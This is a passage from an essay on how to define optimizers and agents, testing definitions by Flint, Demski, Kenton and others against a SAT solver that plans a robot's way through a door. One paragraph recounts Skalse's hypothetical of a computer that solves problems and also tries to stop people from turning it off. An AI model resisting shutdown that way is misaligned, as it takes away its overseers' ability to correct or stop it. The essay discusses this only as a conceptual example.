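*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) calls something an *optimizing system* if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. A growing tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley are also optimizing systems. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in but never brings spilled water back.

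The definition applies to whole physical systems, including computers. A short program can find the square root of two by gradient descent, improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps move it back towards the right answer. Flint treats a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system whose target is the set of physical states in which its memory holds the solution.

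Some bare solvers are already optimizing systems under Flint's definition. Walksat, which repeatedly changes one variable to reduce the number of false clauses, can start from any assignment. If someone changes a few values halfway through, it will repair any clauses that become false as it would any others. Tableau is more fragile because it relies on a record of what it has already ruled out. If someone overwrites a variable, the record no longer matches the assignment, and the program may report that a solvable formula has no solution. So two programs that solve the same sudoku can differ in whether they meet Flint's definition, although both are optimizers according to Hubinger and colleagues.

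In all of these cases, the target is a state of the computer's memory, even when Walksat works on the door formula. The memory then tends towards "Red, then Go", while the door and the robot do not change.

The connected solver affects the room, but with limited robustness. The room has four possible states, and the robot is in B in two of them. The fixed plan "Red, then Go" leads to B from three of the four. It fails if the robot starts in the first room with the door open, because the red button then closes the door. The basin therefore has three states, only one more than the target. If somebody shuts the door between the two steps, the robot stays in the first room, and nothing corrects this. Flint regards optimization as a matter of degree, with a ball in a valley at the weak end and a ball guarded by a robot further up. The connected solver would be near the weak end and might well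 rank below the ball in the valley.

It does better on what Flint calls *retargetability*, which is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing where a ball rolls requires changing the valley, but changing a few memory cells can be enough to redirect a robot. Flint suggests that changes of this kind may point to something similar to the concept of an agent. Putting a minus sign in front of the number for inB(2) redirects the connected solver. It then returns plans in which the robot stays in the first room, while the solver's code and the robot's motors remain unchanged. The bare solver is just as easy to redirect, because changing one given digit of the sudoku changes the solution that the memory moves towards.

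### Is it a mistake to ask about the solver alone?

Flint also argues that "is X an optimizer?" often has no answer when X is part of a larger system. A person trying to earn money needs a working liver, but asking whether the liver is optimizing their income would be odd. Asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting doesn't make sense either. On this view, one should ask whether the whole is an optimizing system.

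This objection applies to whether a solver is an agent, though perhaps only in part. Flint accepts that some systems divide fairly clearly into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, such as a robot and the vase it moves. In the door example, the computer and robot can be separated from the door in the same way. It is harder to divide the computer and robot further and say whether the agent is the solver, the formula or the motor controller. All three are necessary to get the robot into B, just as a person's liver is necessary for that person to earn money.

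Skalse had already considered a related challenge to his own distinction, that a formal optimizer is just an environment optimizer whose target is a state of its own computer. This is close to how Flint's essay describes gradient descent. Skalse replied by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. He argued that the two are clearly different, and not because the second is more powerful, since the first might be the better solver. Flint's terms can describe the difference too: both computers move towards having a solution in memory, but the second continues to do so when somebody tries to turn it off. What Skalse treats as a difference in kind then becomes a difference in robustness. But a measure that only counted disturbances would miss why people care about this particular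 one.

Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class of optimizing systems, which contains the robot but not the tree. A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that it never explains what distinguishes this smaller class, and proposed that "agency = optimization + learning". On that account, an agent can steer a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The connected solver can't, because it would need different formulas for a room where the red button works and a room where the green one does, and it has no way to find out which room it is in.

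*What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a short forum exchange, contains an informal version of Flint's idea. One participant writes that a thing is more like an optimizer the more it converges on a target regardless of starting conditions and obstacles. Language models trained only to predict text score low, because a different prompt can radically change their behaviour, whereas the Go program AlphaGo always tries to win. If we treat the formula as the solver's prompt, the bare solver resembles the language model, since its output depends entirely on that formula. The solver together with the dynamics and the goal is more like AlphaGo, because it will still search for a way into B if an engineer changes the clauses for the starting state.

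### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly because Hubinger and colleagues had restricted "optimizer" to systems that search. A *selection* process can try any option in a space, get feedback on how good it is, and try another. Only the final choice counts, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. A *control* process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, has sensors and actuators and takes exactly one path through the world. Every decision counts and affects what the process can do next.

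The planning solver is clearly on the selection side. It can set Go(0) to true, find a contradiction and go back, losing only time. A robot that drives into B cannot undo this, because the rules of the room keep it there.

Demski asked when a powerful controller becomes an agent, and compared five things. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down anywhere in it. A guided missile can also have a simple model of the world to track its target, but Demski thought real missiles probably steer by formulas rather than search. A chess program searches through a great many moves before choosing one. Demski wrote that a controller that searches like this seems clearly agent-like, but he thought that things become agent-like somewhere before that point.

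His examples gain feedback, a world model and search, roughly in that order. The connected solver does not fit this order because it has a world model and search, as the chess program does, but lacks the feedback that even the thermostat has. So even if agency begins somewhere between the thermostat and the chess program, that does not settle whether the connected solver is an agent.

The chess program is also an example of putting a search inside a controller, which Demski considered the best known way to build a powerful one. Such a program does well as a selector if it finds options that score high in its model, and as a controller if it gets results in the real environment. If an electrician swaps the wires behind the buttons, the connected solver still performs perfectly as a selector, because it finds the one plan that satisfies its formula. But it fails completely as a controller,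 because the robot presses a button that no longer works and never gets out of the first room.

Control can also occur inside a search. A good search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and it cannot recover the time each evaluation takes. Demski argued that the algorithm is in this respect a controller whose target is to find a solution quickly. The same holds for a SAT solver choosing which variable to guess next, even on a sudoku. So the bare solver contains a controller, although it controls only the solver's own search.

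Demski tried several ways to make the distinction exact and found a problem with each. Selection might require perfect feedback on every option, but many search algorithms have to work with rough estimates. The best candidate was that selection is *offline*, so only the end result matters, whereas control is *online*, so every result along the way matters. But evolution by natural selection seems online by this test, and he was sure that it belongs with selection. He ended up doubting that selection and control are two kinds of object. They may be two kinds of analysis, so that someone could treat the same chess program as a selector when studying its search and as a controller when it plays a real opponent.

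This last suggestion works well for the solver. Kautz and Selman were analysing selection when they measured how long a solver takes to satisfy a formula. A person who watches whether the robot gets through the door is analysing control. Both may be studying the same machine, without having to decide what it really is. But the choice of analysis isn't entirely free, because if nobody uses the printed plan, there is no control to analyse.

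### Searching a map and searching the world

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, thought that Demski's intuition was usually about whether the options are in a model (the *map*) or in the world itself (the *territory*). A route planner searches a map, while a thermostat works directly on the territory.

Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that is no heavier than a reference weight. With a balance, they can compare each rock with the reference weight, throw away those that are too heavy, and keep the heaviest of the rest. This is a search in the territory. They can also weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers. This search in the map needs an extra step, finding the chosen rock in the pile, which can be difficult if nobody labelled the rocks.

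The planning solver stops just before this extra step, which the motor controller then takes. The planner's list of which number stands for which action serves the same purpose as the labels on the rocks. If Red(0) and Green(0) are swapped in the list, a correct solution leads to the wrong button, just as a correct row in the spreadsheet can lead to the wrong rock. The tabular learner did not need the extra step during training because it tried out its options in the room itself.

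People can make a map before they know what they will use it for, and then reuse it many times. The engineer, the security guard and someone who wants a prediction can all use the same 22 clauses that describe the room. A search in the territory makes fewer assumptions, so less can go wrong. Wentworth notes that many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system isn't quite right.

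According to the essay, a search in a map looks "less like a thermostat and more like an agent", possibly because maps generalize to new tasks. If that is right, the planning solver is somewhat agent-like before anything carries out its plan. But the solver searches a sudoku formula, which is a map of a puzzle, in the same way, so searching a map may be part of what makes something an agent, but it can't be enough.

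Some readers doubted the distinction. One argued that maps are physical too, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. Another recalled the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that the same thermostat could control the water level in a tub or the speed of a car. On this view, the thermostat may be searching a map that leaves out almost everything, and the door formula is a larger map that still leaves out a great deal.

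### Sensing and acting over time

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed an older definition in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), when many companies were calling their software "agents". They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. Their standard for an agenda is low, since they accept the thermostat as an agent.

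Franklin and Graesser don't count an ordinary payroll program as an agent, even if its input can be called sensing the world and its output acting on it. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then stops until somebody starts it again. The bare solver and the planning solver fail for the same reasons. The connected solver also fails, because it acts on the room but doesn't sense it. To pass, it would need a camera and a loop that writes a new formula from what the camera shows. The solver would still run and stop as before, so the agent would be the whole loop.

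### Where the definitions divide

The terms are still unsettled. Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, calls an agent a special type of optimization process, one that is "trying" to bring about the changes it makes. On its page *Defining optimization*, it describes finding a formal definition of optimization as one of its core research problems. But the existing definitions disagree about the three systems in a fairly regular way.

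| Definition | Bare solver | Planning solver | Connected solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: searches with an explicit objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent: searches over its own action | No, unless printing counts as acting | No, unless printing counts as acting | Yes, if the robot is part of the system |
| Optimizing system, with the target in the room | No | No | Barely |
| Environment optimizer | No | Disputed | Yes, while the formula fits the room |
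| Controller of the room | No | No | Weakly, since it gets no feedback |
| Autonomous agent: senses and acts over time | No | No | No, because it doesn't sense |

Under a definition by structure, the planning solver can qualify as an agent before its plan is carried out, because it has finished its search by the time it prints the plan. Under most definitions by effect, the solver cannot qualify until something carries out the plan, and Franklin and Graesser also require the system to sense what happens. Hubinger's definition requires both an internal search and a connection to the system's own external actions.

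A change to the system can also affect whether it meets one kind of definition but not the other. If someone cuts the cable to the robot, the solver still searches in the same way but no longer affects the room. If the engineer replaces the solver with the two rules it found, the system no longer searches, but the robot gets through the door more reliably than before.

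## Tests that ask whether the solver adapts when the world changes

The definitions so far classify a system by how it works inside or by what it does to the room. Another approach is to change only how the room works and see whether the system behaves differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

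The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as systems that are "moved by reasons". A firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

### A mouse on ice

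In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese if it stays on its feet and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if it knows the ice has become so slippery that it usually lands on the side it didn't choose. If both changes happen at once, right is best again.

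The causal model of the mouse example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism of the position is the slip probability, the mechanism of the reward is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The mouse is an agent because its decision rule depends on the other two mechanisms.

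The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If somebody moves the cheese in a single run, after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse goes right and misses it. Moving the cheese this way changes an ordinary variable and doesn't show whether the mouse is an agent. If the cheese stays in its new place for many runs, the mouse can learn, and the test is whether its decision rule changes.

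Two further checks distinguish goals from means and decisions from mere correlations. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Suppose instead that the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. If the decision rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what the choice would cause.

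Kenton and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that varies one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and they proved that it labels decisions and goals correctly. The proof assumes that agents choose optimally after every change, that the changes reach them in a form they can respond to, and that an agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one.

### Thermostats and policies that have stopped learning

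By this test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold. But the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same holds for most policies trained with reinforcement learning. After training, the policy no longer adapts to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

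The tabular learner by the door is therefore an agent while it is still updating its table and stops being one when somebody switches the updating off, even if the robot moves in exactly the same way before and after. Kenton and colleagues grant that having to look at how a system came about can seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

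### Rewiring the buttons

None of the examples in *Discovering Agents* is a SAT solver, so applying its test to one goes beyond what the paper claims. The 25 clauses describe a room in which the red button works the door. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires so that the green button works the door and the red button does nothing.

With the old formula, the solver still prints "Red, Go", and the robot gets stuck in the first room. To correct the formula, someone has to replace Red with Green in the eight clauses, out of 25, that describe how the door changes. The same chain of deductions then leads to a single solution, "Green, Go". The solver's code is identical in both cases, so the plan adapts only if someone updates the formula.

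Kenton and colleagues criticized Flint's definition for not specifying which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Their own test gives an answer for the solver, but that answer depends on where one draws the boundary.

If the formula is stored inside the solver and nobody can edit it, the solver fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat. It searches through plans using a complete model of a room, but the model describes the room as it was before the electrician changed it.

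The case is harder when the solver takes the formula as its input. If the electrician only swaps the wires, the plan stays the same and the solver fails. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if someone suitably informed them of the change, and they mention that one can do this in ordinary language. The only way to inform a solver of anything is to edit its formula. If the electrician also edits the eight clauses, that informs the solver, and its next plan is right. By contrast, a thermostat has no input through which anyone could inform it that the heater now cools the room.

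One might object that the solver would respond in the same way to a false formula, but a person who hears a false report about the buttons will also press the wrong one. A better objection is that the solver's rule for turning formulas into plans never changes. If the formula is an ordinary input, like the temperature for a thermostat, the solver has only applied its old rule to a new input, and no mechanism has adapted. But if the formula is part of the mechanism that produces the plan, that mechanism has adapted.

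The definition doesn't settle which of these is right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism in general terms, pointing out that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In its version of the mouse example, where the mouse can see where the cheese is, the algorithm finds an agent if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms and finds none if the modeller doesn't, although the models with and without those labels are essentially the same.

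The solver and the engineer who writes its formula, taken together as one system, pass these tests easily. The engineer sees the robot fail, discovers that the red button doesn't work and edits the clauses, and the solver then prints "Green, Go". A program that learned the dynamics from a camera could replace the engineer.

The test also has a technical problem with solvers, wherever the boundary is. To find out whether the open door is a goal or a means, it checks whether the plan still depends on the wiring when the robot no longer needs an open door. If the robot could drive through a closed door, a solver that looks for the shortest plan would return "Go" whatever the buttons did, and the test would correctly classify the open door as a means. A solver with a fixed horizon of two steps would have several solutions to choose from. It might return a different one for each wiring, for reasons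 unrelated to the goal, and the test could then wrongly classify the open door as a goal. The proof rules this out by assuming that an agent always picks the same one of several equally good rules, but an ordinary SAT solver isn't guaranteed to do this.

### Who makes the decision?

If the solver and the engineer together are an agent, which of them decides what the robot does? An appendix to *Discovering Agents* gives a similar example. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. In a causal model with all three variables, the blueprint is classified as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is classified as the decision instead. Kenton and colleagues consider both results reasonable.

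The formula corresponds to the blueprint, the plan to the thermometer, and the robot's arrival in B to the correct reading. In a model that includes the formula, the engineer makes the decision by writing it, and the solver only turns it into a plan. The solver looks like a decision-maker mainly when the model leaves out the engineer's work, because then the plan itself changes to suit the wiring and so is the decision.

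We still can't ignore the solver when asking what the whole system is trying to do. Another example in the paper is a common design in reinforcement learning, the *actor-critic*, in which one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring and the other (the actor) uses those estimates to choose actions. The actor's rule responds only indirectly, through the critic, to how actions change the environment. It is a mistake to model the actor as a mere mechanism and the critic as the only agent, though this can seem reasonable. The critic then seems to be trying only to make accurate estimates, and the model misses that the system is trying to influence the environment. We could make the same mistake with the engineer and the solver, because the engineer only describes a room and the solver only fills in variables, yet together they get a robot through a door. The parallel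 is imperfect, because training shapes both the actor and the critic, while the solver stays as it is.

### Adapting to the world or to a model of it

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) developed the causal definition into three conditions for *functional agency*. The system must generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment. It must be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes (an *outcome model*). And it must be able to adapt its behaviour when the outcome model changes, so that it does at least as well at its objective as before.

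Each condition comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but doesn't model outcomes or adapt. A self-driving car predicts what steering and braking will do and adjusts to road conditions. A robotic gripper can also change the parameters of its policy after a failed grasp, and a human can give up a whole strategy and try another. None of this requires a system to choose its own goals, which Miehling and colleagues treat as a stronger condition than functional agency, or autonomy in choosing the means.

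The solver with a fixed formula has an outcome model of the same general kind as the car's, since it covers what would happen under any action the robot might take. But the solver adapts no better than the thermostat.

The solver that accepts new formulas perhaps meets the adaptation condition too easily. That condition refers to changes in the outcome model, whereas the definition by Kenton and colleagues refers to changes in how actions affect the world. If the formula is the outcome model, the solver satisfies the condition as worded, because it makes a new plan for each new formula. It would do this even if nobody ever checked whether the formula matched the room.

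### Agent or device?

All these tests require somebody to change the world, or at least to work out what would happen if it changed. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed a test that works from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. Following Dennett, they compare two ways of explaining the record. One treats the system as a *device* and describes directly which outputs follow which inputs. The other treats it as an *agent* and describes the goal it pursues. If both are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

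P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over many possible agents with different goals. M_d is the same probability averaged over many possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The test compared possible agents, which each head for one balloon and sometimes make mistakes, with possible devices, which choose each move from the last move and what is directly in front of them. It classed the object as a device with near certainty when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and as an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It still classed the object as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classed an object that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say the object wanted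 to avoid walls.

In the door example, suppose the robot has four options at each step (red, green, drive or nothing), driving at a closed door has no effect, and there is no time limit. An observer sees the robot press red and drive through. A device explanation that starts with no information about what the robot does in each situation gives each action a probability of 1/4, so M_d is 1/16. Under an agent explanation, the robot wants to be in B and picks the best action with some unknown reliability. The chance of two best actions in a row, averaged over all reliabilities from 0 to 1, is 1/3. If getting into B is the only goal under consideration, the probability that the robot is an agent is 16/19, or about 0.84.

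Now the electrician swaps the wires without changing the robot or the solver, and the robot takes the same two actions. A robot with the goal of being in B would have pressed green at both steps, so M_g drops to 1/27 and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.37.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach, which they describe as asking whether knowing a system's objective lets one compress its behaviour, that is, describe it more briefly. The first is that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, any description of what it does is already too short to compress. The door calculation shows a similar problem. It gave 0.84 because there was only one possible goal. If the observer starts with sixteen equally likely goals and only one supports the plan, the result is 0.25. Two button presses are too little evidence to offset the larger number of possible goals.

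The second objection is that the approach uses only a system's actual behavior, so it can classify something that is optimal by accident, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent. If someone writes "Red, Go" on a card for no reason and the robot follows the card, the result is 0.84, the same as for a plan from the solver. This seems the more serious objection for the question about solvers, because the card would keep working until somebody changed the wires, so more data from the same room would not help.

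The approaches also disagree about policies that have stopped learning. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo without its search, which is a neural network that reacts to the board. "It wants to win" is a far simpler description of this network than a huge list of numbers. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count such a network as an agent on its own, because it would play the same moves if the rules changed. Both can be right, since assuming that the network wants to win predicts its moves well in ordinary Go but badly under new rules.

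### Four bits of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues took *Discovering Agents* as their inspiration but wanted a measure that comes in degrees. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is a measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ ( log π\*(D | what is known at D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

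In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The policies π\* model something that pursues the goal with more or less skill. For each possible level of success, π\* is the most random policy that achieves it, so this adds no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and the skill. The mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

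The score can't exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each step. With four options at each of two steps, the robot has 16 possible plans, and the limit is log₂ 4 + log₂ 4 = 4 bits. Only one of the 16 plans takes the robot from behind the closed door into B, so that plan reaches the limit. It gets the same score whether it comes from the solver or from the card with "Red, Go" on it, because the formula depends only on the policy.

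Easier goals give lower scores because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would have succeeded. Six of the 16 plans end with the door open, so if the goal is an open door, "Red, Go" scores only log₂(16/6), about 1.4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues found the same tendency with a simulated walker that must reach a goal beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares.

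After the electrician's visit, "Red, Go" is one of 15 plans that fail. Its score drops to log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The score stays above zero because MEG counts avoiding a goal as well as pursuing it, and the plan is slightly better evidence of a robot that avoids B than of one that acts at random.

| What directs the robot | Score with the old wiring | Score after rewiring |
|---|---|---|
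| Random choices | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A card that reads "Red, Go" | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Solver with a fixed formula | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Solver whose formula the engineer corrects | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The column for the old wiring doesn't distinguish a solver from a card, and only comparing the columns shows which system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not carry over to changed conditions. They suggest that also computing it for altered environments, in the spirit of Kenton and colleagues, might fix this, but they leave that for future work. Combining the two approaches works well in the door example, at least for this one change. It distinguishes the engineer and her solver from the card. It doesn't distinguish the solver with a fixed formula from the card, which seems correct if adapting is what matters.

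MacDermott and colleagues prove that, under MEG, a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect. If nobody carries out the solver's printed plan, the solver therefore scores zero for getting the robot into B, however good the plan is. But if the target is the printout itself, every program that always prints the same thing, including a solver that prints a sudoku, gets the maximum score for some goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very insightful.

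### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Each of these tests requires someone to choose what to include, such as a boundary, a set of variables or a list of possible goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a choice is unavoidable because a system's agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference. The paper starts from a well-known definition in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). Under this definition, an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity and not merely be pushed around by its environment (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate this activity according to norms (*normativity*). Abel and colleagues split the last condition into having goals and adapting to pursue them, and argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice by the observer.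 The door example involves a version of each choice.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | In the door example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Where the system ends | Is the engineer inside it? |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables the causal model contains | Is the formula one of them? |
| It has goals | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | Is "robot in B" a goal or just another clause? |
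| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | Is a new plan for a new formula adaptation, or the old rule at work? |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, they rely on the point from *Discovering Agents* that the choice of variables can decide whether a model contains an agent. They also argue that one can find a goal for anything. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that goal, so an observer needs some further principle to rule out empty goals. Whether a fixed table of situations and actions adapts depends on whether adapting means changing the output with the situation or changing the table itself.

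Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, for later. They argue convincingly that a frame is needed, but it is less clear that the choice of frame is "arbitrary", as they put it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we don't treat a car's speed in a crash as arbitrary. The comparison is limited, though, because physics has rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and there are no such rules for agency yet. Abel and colleagues list the choice of a suitable frame as an open problem. One principle they consider, based on Dennett, is to prefer frames that help to predict or explain what the system does.

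That principle helps decide where to draw the boundary in the door example. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will still get through after the electrician's next visit should include the engineer in the system if she checks the formula every morning, and can leave her out if she has moved to another company. People who draw the boundary differently may disagree about whether the solver is an agent, but they have no reason to disagree about what the robot will do. On this view, frame-dependence replaces the unqualified question of whether the solver is an agent with a more precise one, which has an answer once someone states what the system includes and which changes it has to cope with.

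Fixing a frame can also make measurement possible. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated creatures that catch or dodge falling blocks, each controlled by a network of at most eight on-off nodes. They calculated how much of the immediate cause of each movement lay in the inner nodes and how much in the sensors. Inner nodes accounted for a larger share of the cause in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two. This result depends on which nodes count as inner, but once that is fixed, the share can be calculated.

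Not everyone accepts that agency depends on an observer. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, framed the issue as whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or merely something people ascribe to them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) takes a middle position. It allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and defends one based on deliberating with a model of the world. The planning solver comes fairly close to fitting that concept, even when its formula is outdated.

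*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes accounts based on an observer's interpretation because their results can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It proposes a formal theory meant to cover all levels, up to the level philosophers mean when they discuss free will. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency to how a system is organized, beginning with protocells, which are simple, self-maintaining precursors of living cells. If he is right, an agent's boundary and norms don't depend on what an observer chooses or notices.

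The solver does badly by that standard. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient as a paradigm case of agency. The bacterium needs the sugar to stay alive, whereas the solver needs nothing from the room, and it makes no difference to the program whether the robot reaches B. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on software agents that operate on a public blockchain, discusses what it would take to change this. A cryptographic key can give such a program a persistent identity, and the program has to pay fees to keep running. But the paper leaves open whether paying to survive could become the program's own norm or would remain one imposed by its designers.

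Even under this stricter approach, the solver might be part of a larger agent. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, and that they can support the case for autonomous agency in nonhuman systems that contain humans. The engineer and her solver are a candidate, but correcting a formula when a button fails wouldn't be enough. They would have to form a unit that keeps itself going, which a person and a program she uses at work usually don't.

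## Whether acting well requires a world model, and whether a world model is enough

Shah proposes that a system can't act well without a model of its surroundings, and that an optimizer with such a model is already an agent. The tabular learner looks like a counterexample to the first claim, and the solver that only prints its plan to the second. But several theorems support some version of the first claim, which makes the tabular learner harder to interpret.

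### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that anyone who builds a good regulator has to build a model, whether they mean to or not. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy of Z, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

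The theorem is that in the simplest of the best regulators, the response is a function of the system's state. In the toggling room, let S be the door before the robot acts and Z the door afterwards. Suppose that when the door is closed, the robot sometimes presses red and sometimes waits. The door then sometimes ends up open and sometimes closed. The outcomes would vary less if the robot shifted towards whichever is more common, so it isn't one of the best regulators. One of the best regulators may still act at random where this doesn't affect the outcome, for instance by sometimes pressing the useless green button when the door is open. The simplest ones lack this unnecessary variety, so they have one response for each state, such as "closed: Red; open: wait".

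Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Their paper had more than 1,700 citations by 2024, when the essay *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* noted the debate over whether the paper proves what its title claims.

The usual criticism is that this is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just copies the system's state to its output would count. He also noted that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of that state, so it doesn't have to infer anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) added in *General agents contain world models* that the regulator could even respond the same way in every state. If the door had a bar that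 always opened it, the rule "push the bar" would be a perfect regulator and count as a model of the door. The entropy measure also ignores which outcome occurs, so a robot that always leaves the door closed does as well as one that always leaves it open.

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions. Suppose the robot inspects the wiring in the evening, gets its orders in the morning, and has to remember as little as possible in between. If the only possible order is "open the door", it only needs to remember which button is more likely to work. If it may also be offered a choice between a small certain reward and a gamble on the red button, it has to remember how likely that button is to work. If the possible orders vary enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best decisions contains exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what the robot has seen.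 The robot therefore has to keep a model because its possible tasks vary and it must remember as little as possible.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version of the theorem for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge but still aims for low entropy, a case Wentworth had been unsure about. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The paper takes this as a sign that the 1970 theorem does not easily generalize, and develops the intuition behind it in another way.

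### Coping with changes to the world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied systems that must act well under many changes to their environment, not just in one fixed situation. The system is told what has changed but has no chance to practise. They proved that if it makes optimal decisions across a large enough range of changes, one can reconstruct the environment's causal structure and probabilities from those decisions.

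Their theorem covers tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment. This excludes pressing buttons but includes a guard guessing whether a door is open, with a point for each correct guess. Suppose the door is open 20% of the time, so her best guess is "closed". A colleague announces that he will wedge the door open on some fraction q of occasions and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that it is open becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 3/8. A perfect guesser therefore switches to "open" at 3/8, and anyone who sees her switch there can calculate the original 20%. The proof uses the same method of mixing changes in different proportions, finding where the best decision switches, and calculating the probabilities from these points.

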